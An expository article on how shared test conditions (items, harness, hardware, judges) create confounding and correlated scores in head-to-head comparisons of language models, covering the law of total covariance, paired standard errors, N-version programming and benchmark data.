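# Shared test conditions in head-to-head comparisons of machine-learning systems: confounding and conditional independence

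## What two systems share when they are tested against each other

A head-to-head comparison of machine-learning systems gives two or more systems the same test and compares their scores. Researchers use these comparisons to rank language models, and companies use them to choose which model to deploy. The competitors (A and B for short) usually answer the same questions on the same machines under the same judge, so their scores rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to which one is better. Statisticians describe this with two ideas. Confounding occurs when a third factor produces a difference or an association that people mistake for an effect of the things under study. Conditional independence holds when two quantities carry no further information about each other once a third factor is known.

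When the AI company Anthropic recently released its model Claude Fable 5.1, for example, it published a table that also covered two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. One of the tests was Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, in which a model plans a scientific investigation, carries it out in a computer terminal and checks its own work. According to the software vendor Vellum, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap of 4.3 percentage points.

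Two models in a comparison like this share more than the tasks. A prompt describes each task, or test item, and the form the answer should take. A program called a harness passes the models' commands to a computer and returns the results. The computer has a processor, a memory limit and usually a time limit. Sampling settings control how much chance enters the output, since a language model draws each next piece of text at random from a weighted list. A judge, which may be a script that runs checks, a human reader or another language model, scores the output. Anything in these test conditions that affects both models' scores is a shared factor.

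### Scores and error bars

A score is the mark a competitor earns on one item, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If A gets only the first three items right on a four-item test and B gets only the first two, A's mean score is 0.75 and B's is 0.50, so the gap is 0.25.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely scores scatter. Each of B's scores lies 0.5 from its mean, so B's variance is 0.25. The same calculation for A gives 0.1875. Covariance measures whether two sets of scores vary together. It is the average, across items, of the product of A's and B's differences from their means. In the four-item test it is 0.125, and the positive sign means that A and B tend to succeed on the same items. Correlation is covariance divided by the square root of each variance, which puts it on a fixed scale from −1 to 1, and here it is about 0.58.

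These numbers describe one particular set of items, but most people who run a test care about the ability behind it. Another equally good set would have given somewhat different means, and the standard error estimates how far a mean would typically move from one such set to another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions of which A gets 50 right and B gets 52. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so luck in the choice of questions often produces a lead of two, even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question. If a model's answers vary between runs, that adds a second source of chance.

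Longer tests have smaller standard errors, but halving the standard error requires four times as many items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", that score 65.5% and 63.0% on MATH, a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Analysts commonly draw an error bar extending 1.96 standard errors either side of an estimate and call it a 95% confidence interval.

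If the errors in the two means are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For the Claude comparison, Vellum gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so the standard error of the gap would be roughly 5 to 6.4 points, which is more than the 4.3-point gap itself. By this calculation, the table gives little reason to prefer Opus 5. But both models took the same test, so the assumption of independent errors may not hold.

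Two scores are independent if learning one tells nothing about the other, as with two tosses of a coin. Conditioning on a factor means looking only at cases where that factor has a given value, and it can turn dependent scores into independent ones. Suppose a test has 16 easy items and 16 hard ones, and the competitors' results fall out like this:

| Items | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
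|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (16) | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard (16) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All (32) | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Among the easy items, B succeeds on 9 of the 12 that A got right and on 3 of the 4 that A got wrong, or 75% in both cases. Among the hard items, the figure is 25% in both cases. Within each group, A's result doesn't help predict B's, so the results are conditionally independent given difficulty. Across both groups together, the results are dependent, because B succeeds on 10 of the 16 items that A got right but only 6 of the 16 that A got wrong. This happens even though neither system influenced the other, since A's success makes it more likely that the item was easy, and B also does better on easy items.

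Each score can be split into a conditional mean, which is a competitor's expected score on one particular item under fixed conditions, and a residual, which is whatever remains after subtracting that mean. Miller writes this as s = x + ε. If A would answer a certain question correctly in three runs out of four, its conditional mean there is 0.75, so a right answer leaves a residual of 0.25 and a wrong one a residual of −0.75. Difficulty is part of x. It is harder to tell whether ε also contains anything shared, and much of the statistics of model comparison depends on the answer.

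### Three roles a shared factor can play

In the example above, difficulty is a common cause of both scores. A causal diagram, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, would have arrows from difficulty to A's score and to B's score, and no arrow between the scores. If difficulty moves both scores by the same amount, it cannot favour either competitor. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, makes this assumption explicit by writing a score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question that is the same for every model, and a residual. Subtracting B's score from A's on the same question cancels the question's effect.

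A common cause therefore leaves the gap unbiased but changes its error bar, by an amount that depends on the covariance of the two scores. Galleon's and Dreadnought's scores on MATH have a correlation of 0.50. Their gap of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 1 point if an analyst ignores that the questions were the same, and Miller gets 0.7 from the question-by-question differences. The reduction can be smaller on real data. When Mandujano Reyes compared six small, older models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects, the standard error of a gap fell from about 1.6 points to about 1.3. The best and worst of the six were 5.3 points apart, and several neighbours in the ranking were only one or two points apart, so a few tenths of a point in the error bar can matter.

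The situation is different when the factor takes one value for A and another for B. In Wang's everyday example, A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's. B may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. If both exams are random draws from the same stock of questions, the difference in difficulty is due to chance, and a correctly computed error bar accounts for it. If instead last year's examiners set easier questions, the score gap is biased, and adding more questions of the same two kinds makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

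Something similar happens with published scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a terminal, OpenAI reports 88.0 for its model GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reports 88.0 for Claude Mythos 5 on a harness Anthropic chose, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The models appear tied, but GPT-5.5 scored only about 81 on Anthropic's harness. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) expresses an observed difference as the true effect plus a bias term. With Anthropic's harness as the standard, the true gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 is about 81 − 88 = −7 points, and the bias from the change of set-up is about 88 − 81 = +7 points, so the observed difference is zero.

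The diagram for this case has a single score, with arrows pointing to it from the choice of competitor and from the harness. The company that ran the test also belongs in the diagram, with one arrow to the competitor, because companies tend to test their own models, and another to the harness. This adds a second route between competitor and score, through the company and the harness. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) uses the standard term "backdoor path" for a route like this, which begins with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. Running both competitors on the same harness closes this path.

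Testing two systems under the same conditions does not guarantee that the result would be the same under other conditions. Competitors may react differently to the same conditions, which statisticians call an interaction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that hardware settings alone could move a model's score by 6 points. It also describes a task that calls for fitting a statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages, which works with plenty of memory, but with little memory the installation crashes before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. A tight memory limit therefore favours writing from scratch, while a generous one lets the models that install packages succeed, even though both competitors run on identical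 machines in each case.

An arrow diagram shows interaction poorly. It has one arrow from the competitor to the score and another from the memory limit to the score, and it would look the same if memory helped every competitor equally. The writer has to state in words that the competitor's effect depends on the limit. Because of this dependence, there is no single true gap between competitors. Each set of conditions has its own gap, and an average over conditions depends on how much weight each set gets.

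The Terminal-Bench figures may also contain an interaction. GPT-5.5 leads Mythos 5 by 88.0 to 84.3 in OpenAI's published scores but trails it by about 7 points on Anthropic's harness. If each company ran both models under its own set-up, then which model leads depends on the set-up. If OpenAI took the Mythos 5 score from somewhere else, some of GPT-5.5's 3.7-point lead could be the kind of bias that produced the apparent tie. Readers can't tell which is the case from the scores alone, which is a good reason to publish the set-up with them.

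Which of these roles a factor plays depends on how it enters the comparison. The same memory limit can lower both systems' scores alike on demanding tasks, bias the gap between them if it applies to only one system, or reverse the gap if one system handles it better.

### Two meanings of "confounding"

People use the word "confounding" both for a common cause of two scores and for a condition that differs between competitors. Using one word for both is confusing but understandable, because in each case a third factor creates an association between two things that is easy to misread. Item difficulty creates an association between A's score and B's score, and the harness, when it differs between competitors, creates one between a competitor's identity and its score.

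Both readings have a long history. Greenland and colleagues trace the idea of confounded effects, which is the worry about the harness, to John Stuart Mill. In 1843 he required that the known circumstances of an experiment have no effects that could be confused with those of the agent under study. The statisticians Karl Pearson and George Yule made early attempts to quantify the idea. They studied spurious correlation, where two quantities move together without either affecting the other, which is much closer to the case of difficulty.

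The modern definition can accommodate both, provided one states which effect is in question. In VanderWeele and Shpitser's version, the effect of an exposure on an outcome is unconfounded, given certain other variables, if the outcomes that would have occurred under each exposure are independent of the exposure actually received. If the exposure is the choice of competitor and the outcome is the score, difficulty is not a confounder when A and B both answer every item, because it is unrelated to the choice of competitor. If the exposure is instead A's score and the outcome is B's, difficulty opens a backdoor path between them. Treating the correlation between their scores as evidence that one system had copied from the other would overlook this confounding.

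The remedy is to name what the factor confounds. A common cause such as difficulty confounds the association between the scores. A condition that differs between the competitors confounds the gap, and this is confounding of the comparison in the strict sense. Anthropic has the gap in mind when it warns that any component of the test system "can act as a confounder", since its worry is that a two-point lead might come from a bigger machine. Interaction is best kept under its own name. (Greenland and his co-authors record two further uses of "confounding". One is for designs that cannot separate main effects from interactions, the other for statistics such as the odds ratio, which can change when an analyst splits the data by a third factor even if there is no bias.)

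Whether a built-in difference between competing systems counts as confounding depends on the question. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards flagged some test prompts sent to Claude Fable 5. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, and evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had written each answer. Through the programming interface that most evaluators used, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and evaluators could either score the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators measured Fable 5 without the older model's help, and others measured what a customer would get. The refusals and substitutions are part of the product, so they should count for a customer choosing between products, but they confound the comparison for a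 researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 can do.

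## How a shared factor makes two scores move together

When two competitors answer the same items, their scores can move together in two ways. Their conditional means can vary together, because both do well on easy items and badly on hard ones. Their residuals can also vary together, if the luck that helps A on an item tends to help B on it too. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of the two scores into these two parts.

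### The law of total covariance

Each score splits, as before, into a conditional mean and a residual: s_A = x_A + ε_A and s_B = x_B + ε_B. The covariance of two sums expands in the same way as a product of two sums, which gives four pieces:

Cov(s_A, s_B) = Cov(x_A, x_B) + Cov(x_A, ε_B) + Cov(ε_A, x_B) + Cov(ε_A, ε_B)

Both of the mixed pieces, which pair a conditional mean with a residual, are zero. On any one item, x_A is fixed and ε_B averages zero over repeated runs, so their product averages zero. Because this is true for every item, the product also averages zero over the whole test. The same reasoning applies to ε_A and x_B.

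That leaves the covariance of the residuals. Since each residual averages zero on every item, this is simply the average, across items, of the covariance that the two residuals have on a single item. Writing E for that average, and a vertical bar for "on a given item", the law is

Cov(s_A, s_B) = Cov(x_A, x_B) + E[Cov(ε_A, ε_B | item)]

If the two scores are conditionally independent given the item, their residuals have zero covariance on every item. Only Cov(x_A, x_B) remains, so all the association between the scores comes from the items. Wang drops the residual covariance for language models, reasoning that separate random predictions on a given question are independent.

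The earlier test of 16 easy and 16 hard items provides a check. Each competitor had a success rate of 0.75 on the easy items and 0.25 on the hard ones. These rates are 0.25 above and below the overall mean of 0.50, so the covariance of the conditional means is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Counting gives the same covariance. Both competitors were right on the same 10 of the 32 items, a proportion of 0.3125, which is 0.0625 more than the 0.25 expected if their scores were independent.

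The same algebra applies if a prompt or a memory limit takes the item's place, with x as the expected score under one particular prompt or limit.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem long before people compared language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together only once in a million. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why writing the versions separately is not enough to make them fail independently.

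Their model starts from a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input, θ is the proportion of that population whose programs would fail on it. Now pick two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On a given input each fails with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ². For an input that itself comes up at random, the chance that both fail is the average of θ² over inputs:

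P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the programs failed independently, they would both fail with probability equal to the squared mean of θ. Because a variance is never negative, they fail together at least that often, and more often unless θ is the same for practically every input. This is a special case of the law of total covariance. The residual covariance is zero and both programs have the same conditional mean, θ, so the covariance of their conditional means is the variance of θ.

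Eckhardt and Lee use "independent" to describe how the programs are picked, which does not make their failures independent. They compare the situation to tossing two similar coins under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, where independence would give 0.25.

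A difference of 0.01 looks harmless, but the effect can be enormous when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with only five possible inputs:

| Input | Share of uses | θ (chance that a program fails) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
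| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

A randomly chosen program fails in 0.58% of uses. Two programs fail together in 0.37% of uses, roughly 110 times the rate of about 0.0034% expected if failures were independent. When one program fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input was number 3 or number 4, which most programmers get wrong.

A low failure rate therefore does not make failures independent, because dependence comes from how much θ varies. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 uses. If failures were independent, a vote among five such programs would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. In their model, it reduces the rate by about two orders of magnitude, and getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs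 instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ and assumed its distribution, so these figures only illustrate how large the shortfall could be. The direction of the error doesn't depend on that assumption, since it follows from the variance term.

In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write the same program and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reproduced this result with AI coding agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

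### Systems that find different items hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from one population, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. That is a strong assumption, and probably too pessimistic when the two programs have different origins. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, relax it by letting the programs come from two development methods, which might use different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method has its own θ, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

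P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose method A produces programs that fail 20% of the time on one half of the inputs and never on the other half, while method B does the reverse. Each method's programs fail on 10% of inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together on 1% of inputs. The covariance is −0.01, which brings the joint failure rate down to zero.

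Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe the second case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system. They advise measuring the dependence, which seems right for model comparisons as well.

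Applying the formula to test scores takes two small steps. The first is to switch from failures to right answers. A's chance of a right answer is 1 − θ_A and B's is 1 − θ_B, so both deviations from the mean change sign, and their product, and hence the covariance, stays the same. The second is to do without the population of programmers, which has no obvious counterpart in a comparison of two particular models. Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula keeps its form for two known programs. Such a program either always fails on a given input or never does, so its θ is 1 or 0, and the only randomness is in the choice of input. A language model that gives varying answers has a θ between 0 and 1.

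### A worked comparison

Suppose A and B take a test of 150 items, drawn at random from a large stock in which half the items are easy and half are hard. Given the item, their results are independent, and their chances of answering correctly are as follows:

| Items | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (half) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Hard (half) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

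A's conditional mean is 0.25 above its average on an easy item and 0.25 below it on a hard one, and B's is 0.30 above or below. The product of the deviations is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 in both cases, so the covariance is 0.075. For a score of 0 or 1 with mean p, the variance is p(1 − p), which gives 0.21 for A and 0.24 for B. The correlation is 0.075 / √(0.21 × 0.24), or about 0.33.

The error bar on the gap depends on the variance of the difference between the two scores on an item:

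Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

An analyst who treats the scores as independent leaves out the covariance and gets a per-item variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 for the difference. Including the covariance reduces this to 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. Dividing each variance by the 150 items and taking the square root gives standard errors of 0.055 and 0.045. The gap divided by its standard error, called z, is 1.83 without the covariance and 2.24 with it.

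A gap is conventionally called statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96. The estimated gap here is 10 percentage points whether or not the covariance is included, but it is significant only when the covariance is included. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 1.2 to 18.8 points. Leaving the covariance out widens the interval to −0.7 to 20.7 points, which contains zero.

The figure of 0.45 would be correct if A and B had each answered a separate random set of 150 items. They would then need 225 items each to match the precision of the shared test. According to Miller, using the same items lowers the variance of the gap by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where n is the number of items, provided that the residuals of the two models are uncorrelated. In the example, the reduction is 2 × 0.075/150 = 0.001, from 0.003 to 0.002. The standard way to account for this reduction with actual scores is to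 compute the paired standard error.

Of the remaining 0.30, chance in the answers themselves contributes 0.2975 (0.1475 for A and 0.15 for B). The other 0.0025 comes from a mild interaction, since the gap is 5 points on easy items and 15 on hard ones. Sharing the items has removed nearly all of the noise from difficulty, but it cannot remove the chance variation that A and B do not share. Running each model several times per item and averaging the scores would reduce that variation.

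The example can also be changed to illustrate the kind of case Littlewood and Miller had in mind. If B scores 0.30 on the items that are easy for A and 0.90 on those that are hard for A, neither mean changes, but the covariance becomes −0.075, the variance of the difference rises to 0.60 and z falls to 1.58. An analyst who assumed independence would still report 1.83, which this time would overstate the evidence.

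### How much current models share

Wang has collected the most data on how strongly real models agree about which items are hard. Some of it appears in a heatmap, a grid in which colour shows how often an answer was right. Each row is a question, ordered from easiest to hardest, and each column is a model, ordered by overall accuracy. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy also do similarly on individual questions. If the models had unrelated strengths, neighbouring columns would look different.

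The pattern appears on both SWE-bench Verified, in which coding agents try to fix 500 real problems that people reported in open-source software, and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The MATH500 evidence is more useful here because there were about 1,000 answers per model to each question. An average over that many answers has a standard error of at most 0.016, so each cell is close to the conditional mean. Wang had only one answer per model for each SWE-bench problem, so those cells mix the conditional mean with luck. The MATH500 cells also show that weak models usually have some small chance of solving hard questions, where a single run would just record a failure.

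Wang summarizes the results for many tests with the rule of thumb that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two equally accurate models, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of one score, where r is the correlation between the scores, so the rule implies that r is about one half.

A simple model that Wang fitted to the data gives the same number. It assigns two equally accurate competitors the same conditional mean on each item and draws these means from a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the overall accuracy. Most items then have a mean near 0 or 1, so a competitor nearly always fails on them or nearly always succeeds. Half of the variance in a score comes from item difficulty, which the competitors share, and the rest comes from luck, which they don't, so the correlation between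 their scores is one half. By this standard, the correlation of 0.33 in the worked example is lower than is typical.

Other measurements roughly agree. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), an experiment with four models on multiple-choice questions, the correlation between two models' item-by-item results ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* covers 134 systems on all 500 problems. It fits a model with one ability number per system and one difficulty number per problem to 80% of the results. Given a random success and a random failure from the other 20%, the fitted model assigns a higher probability of success to the actual success about 94% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences in ability between the systems, so it cannot be converted into a correlation for any one pair. Still, a single ranking of problems by difficulty seems to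 fit a wide range of systems well.

Closely related systems share far more. Wang also published results for versions of models from training runs, which differ much less than rival products do. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of questions alone produces a standard error of 1.8 points in one such model's score but only 0.22 in the gap between two of them, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 between their conditional means. Including the randomness of a single run raises the standard errors to 2.2 points for a score and 1.9 for a gap, and lowers the correlation to roughly 0.6. So two systems can have difficulty with almost exactly the same problems and still produce scores that are only moderately correlated.

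Wang thinks the resemblance is probably due to developers training current language models on similar data with similar methods. The law of total covariance helps explain the exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to chance behave more like independent competitors, as Eckhardt and Lee's condition would suggest, because a model that guesses among four options has a conditional mean of 0.25 on every item, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. Two results from a system called SWE-Fixer also stand out on SWE-bench Verified, which Wang traces to the use of a fixed filter instead of a fresh draw from the model. When two entries reuse the same answers, they share luck as well as difficulty, so the residual covariance is no longer zero.

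Models with similar accuracy can succeed on different items. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) found this pattern among 1,348 language models tested on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Some of the differences were related to the correct answer, such as whether it was "Yes" or "No". Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but their ranks moved hundreds of places in opposite directions when the analysis excluded the estimated contribution of these answer categories.

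This conflicts with the heatmaps less than it may appear to. If two models are each right half the time and their scores have a correlation of one half, exactly one of them is right on 25% of the items. That figure would be 50% if the scores were independent, so the sharing is substantial, but the two models still differ on about 1,440 items on a test the size of BBH. Wang's rule of thumb describes a typical pair, and a particular pair may share much more or much less. Anyone with the item-by-item results can calculate the covariance for a particular pair instead of assuming the typical value.

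## What conditional independence requires, and which calculations need it

Item-by-item results reveal how strongly two competitors' scores vary together. Putting all of that down to the items takes a further assumption, that nothing else links the scores. Write S_A and S_B for the two scores, and E for whatever the analyst holds fixed. Conditional independence means that

P(S_A, S_B | E) = P(S_A | E) × P(S_B | E)

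for every pair of scores and every value of E. The left side is the probability of seeing the two scores together under E, and the right side multiplies their separate probabilities. Dividing both sides by P(S_A | E) gives P(S_B | S_A, E) = P(S_B | E), so someone who already knows E gains nothing from A's score when predicting B's.

If every score is 0 or 1, conditional independence given E is equivalent to zero residual covariance under each value of E. When scores can take more than two values, conditional independence is the stronger condition. Suppose that on one essay question A earns 0, 5 or 10 points with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and that B passes exactly when A earns 5. The covariance is zero because A's high and low marks cancel out, yet A's mark determines B's result. Zero covariance is enough for error bars, which depend only on covariances, but calculations that multiply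 probabilities need conditional independence.

### Independent competitors and independent items

Conditional independence concerns the results of two competitors on the same item. It is easily confused with item independence, which concerns whether the results on one item help to predict the results on the next.

Independence between items and conditional independence between competitors can each fail while the other holds. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 questions, each translated into ten languages. A model that misses a question in French will probably miss it in German too, so the 2,500 items are not independent, and Miller treats the versions of each question as a cluster. A's and B's answers to any one version can still be conditionally independent. Conversely, when two leaderboard entries reuse the same answers to unrelated problems, the items are independent but the two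 entries' answers to each problem are not conditionally independent.

Dependent items can also make competitors appear linked when they are not. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with a high sea level tend to have expensive bread, although nothing connects the two. Because successive years are not independent draws, the correlation in the record does not reliably indicate a correlation between the underlying probabilities. A test made of a few large clusters carries a similar risk, because it contains far fewer independent observations than items.

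### What the analyst holds fixed

Whether two scores are conditionally independent depends on the choice of E. Let E be the exact item together with all the test conditions. Two fixed models answer in separate runs with independent random numbers, and a fixed rule marks each answer without reference to the other. Given E, each score depends only on that model's random numbers, so the scores are conditionally independent by design.

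The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general theorem, proved by Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma in 1991, that underlies this argument. If direct causes and an error term determine each variable, and the error terms are independent, then each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. The theorem also suggests what can break conditional independence. Two runs that start from the same random seed have related error terms. A judge who reads both answers before marking either lets A's answer affect B's score. An overloaded machine that slows both runs is a common cause, so it belongs in E.

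Conditioning on a summary of the item does not guarantee independence. When a common cause has many possible values, lumping them into a few groups generally leaves some dependence within each group. For instance, a group defined only as chemistry questions still mixes easy and hard ones.

The correct label is another incomplete summary of a test item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated judgments by seven language models on 250 items. Judgments of the same item were too strongly correlated for the usual binomial model, which treats them as independent given the correct label. Separate runs with fresh randomness would be independent given the item, but a confusing item makes a mistake more likely in every run, and the label doesn't record which items are confusing.

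Even a fairly good measure of difficulty can leave much of the common cause uncontrolled. In the earlier test of easy and hard items, each competitor succeeded with probability 0.75 on easy items and 0.25 on hard ones, and the covariance of their scores was 0.0625. Suppose the analyst has only difficulty labels that are right 80% of the time. Among the items labelled easy, 80% are easy and 20% are hard, so

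P(A right) = P(B right) = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

P(both right) = 0.8 × 0.75² + 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.4625

Independence would give 0.65² = 0.4225 for the second figure. The difference of 0.04 is the covariance that remains among items labelled easy, and it is the same among items labelled hard. The labels therefore leave 64% of the original covariance. On items labelled easy, B succeeds 71% of the time if A was right and 54% if A was wrong. Labels that are right 90% of the time would leave 36% of the covariance, and labels that are right 95% of the time would leave 19%.

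Difficulty scores on a continuous scale behave similarly. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, use the standard formula for a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after allowing for a third variable D:

r_AB·D = (r_AB − r_AD × r_BD) / √((1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_BD²))

Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.71 with true difficulty. The product of their correlations with difficulty is about 0.5, so their partial correlation given difficulty is about zero. Now suppose the analyst has only a noisy estimate of difficulty, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the true value. Each score's correlation with the estimate shrinks to −0.57, the product is 0.32, and the partial correlation is 0.18/0.68, or about 0.26. The analyst might take this for a sign of shared errors, but it comes only from the difficulty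 that the estimate missed.

Adding information to E can also do harm if the scores influenced that information. The 16 easy items split into 9 that both competitors solved, 3 that only A solved, 3 that only B solved and 1 that neither solved, which is the split expected under independence. If the analyst discards the items that both solved, B fails on all 3 of the remaining items that A got right and succeeds on 3 of the 4 that A got wrong, so the selection has created a strong negative dependence. A test designer who removes questions because certain models find them too easy creates much the same dependence in later comparisons between those models.

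### Which calculations rely on it

Some common calculations require weaker assumptions than conditional independence, and others require stronger ones. The last column of this table gives the usual error when competitors share more than the calculation allows for. In the two likelihood rows, it gives the usual error when results are related in other ways.

| Calculation | Needed between items | Needed between competitors | Usual error |
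|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of mean scores | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Standard error from item-level differences | Independent items or clusters | Nothing | None |
| Standard error rebuilt from variance components | Independent items or clusters | Uncorrelated residuals, given the item | Too wide |
| Two published error bars combined | Independent items or clusters | Uncorrelated scores overall | Too wide |
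| Win probability from separate score distributions | Nothing | Independent scores overall | Too close to 50%, with ties left out |
| Item response likelihood | Independent responses, given ability and difficulty | The same | Too narrow if items form clusters |
| Bradley–Terry likelihood | Independent comparisons, given the competitors' strengths | Nothing within a comparison | Too narrow if comparisons share items or judges |
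| Accuracy estimated without labels | Nothing for the estimate itself | Independent errors, given the correct label | Accuracy too high |

The difference between two systems' mean scores equals the mean of their item-level differences, however the scores are associated. A standard error computed from those differences also requires no assumption about that association, because the spread of the differences reflects any covariance, whether it comes from the items or from the residuals. The ordinary paired analysis therefore works even when conditional independence fails, provided the items or clusters are independent.

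Someone planning a test has no differences to work with yet, and may rebuild the standard error from estimates of its parts. In Miller's version, with one answer per item from each competitor, the variance of a difference is

Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) + σ_A² + σ_B²

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of the residuals. The derivation leaves out the covariance between residuals on the ground that "cross-model residuals are uncorrelated". In the worked comparison of 150 items, the first three terms came to 0.0025 and the residual variances to 0.1475 and 0.15, for a total of 0.30. If the residuals had a covariance of 0.05, the true variance would be 0.30 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.20. The standard error of the gap would be 3.7 percentage points, while the rebuilt figure would stay at 4.5.

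The formula √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which combines two published error bars, requires the two systems' scores to be uncorrelated across the whole test, where difficulty varies between items. Conditional independence does not guarantee this. In the worked comparison, the systems were independent given the item, but the formula gave a standard error of 5.5 points for the difference instead of 4.5.

The same issue affects a win probability calculated from two separate score distributions. In that comparison, A was right on 70% of items and B on 60%. Multiplying these overall rates suggests that A alone is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of items and B alone on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, so A would win 61% of the items that are not ties. Multiplying separately for easy and hard items, where it is valid, gives 20.5% and 10.5%, so A wins 66% of the items that are not ties.

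The Bradley–Terry model ranks competitors from pairwise preferences. It gives each competitor a strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. The model uses only the outcome of each comparison, so the two outputs being compared need not be independent. However, its likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the outcomes, which assumes that different comparisons are independent given the strengths.

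Estimating accuracy without knowing the right answers leans hardest on conditional independence. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, consider three programs that sort the same items into two classes, α and β. There are eight possible patterns of votes, and because their shares add up to one, counting them supplies seven independent facts. There are also seven unknowns, namely the share φ of items that belong to α and each program's accuracy on each class. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the accuracies on α items and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for those on β items. The share of items that all three programs assign to α is then

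φ a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − φ)(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)

Similar equations cover the other patterns. Together, the equations have two solutions, the correct one and one that swaps the roles of the classes. Multiplying the accuracies is valid only if the programs' errors are independent given the correct class. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues identify this independence as the one remaining assumption and acknowledge that it limits the method's practical use.

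In a simpler case, suppose three programs are each right with probability p on both classes, and their errors are independent. Any two then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement on 68% of items implies an accuracy of 80%. If the programs tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree on 82% of items and still be only 80% accurate. The formula would put their accuracy at 90%, because it counts agreement on wrong answers as evidence of accuracy.

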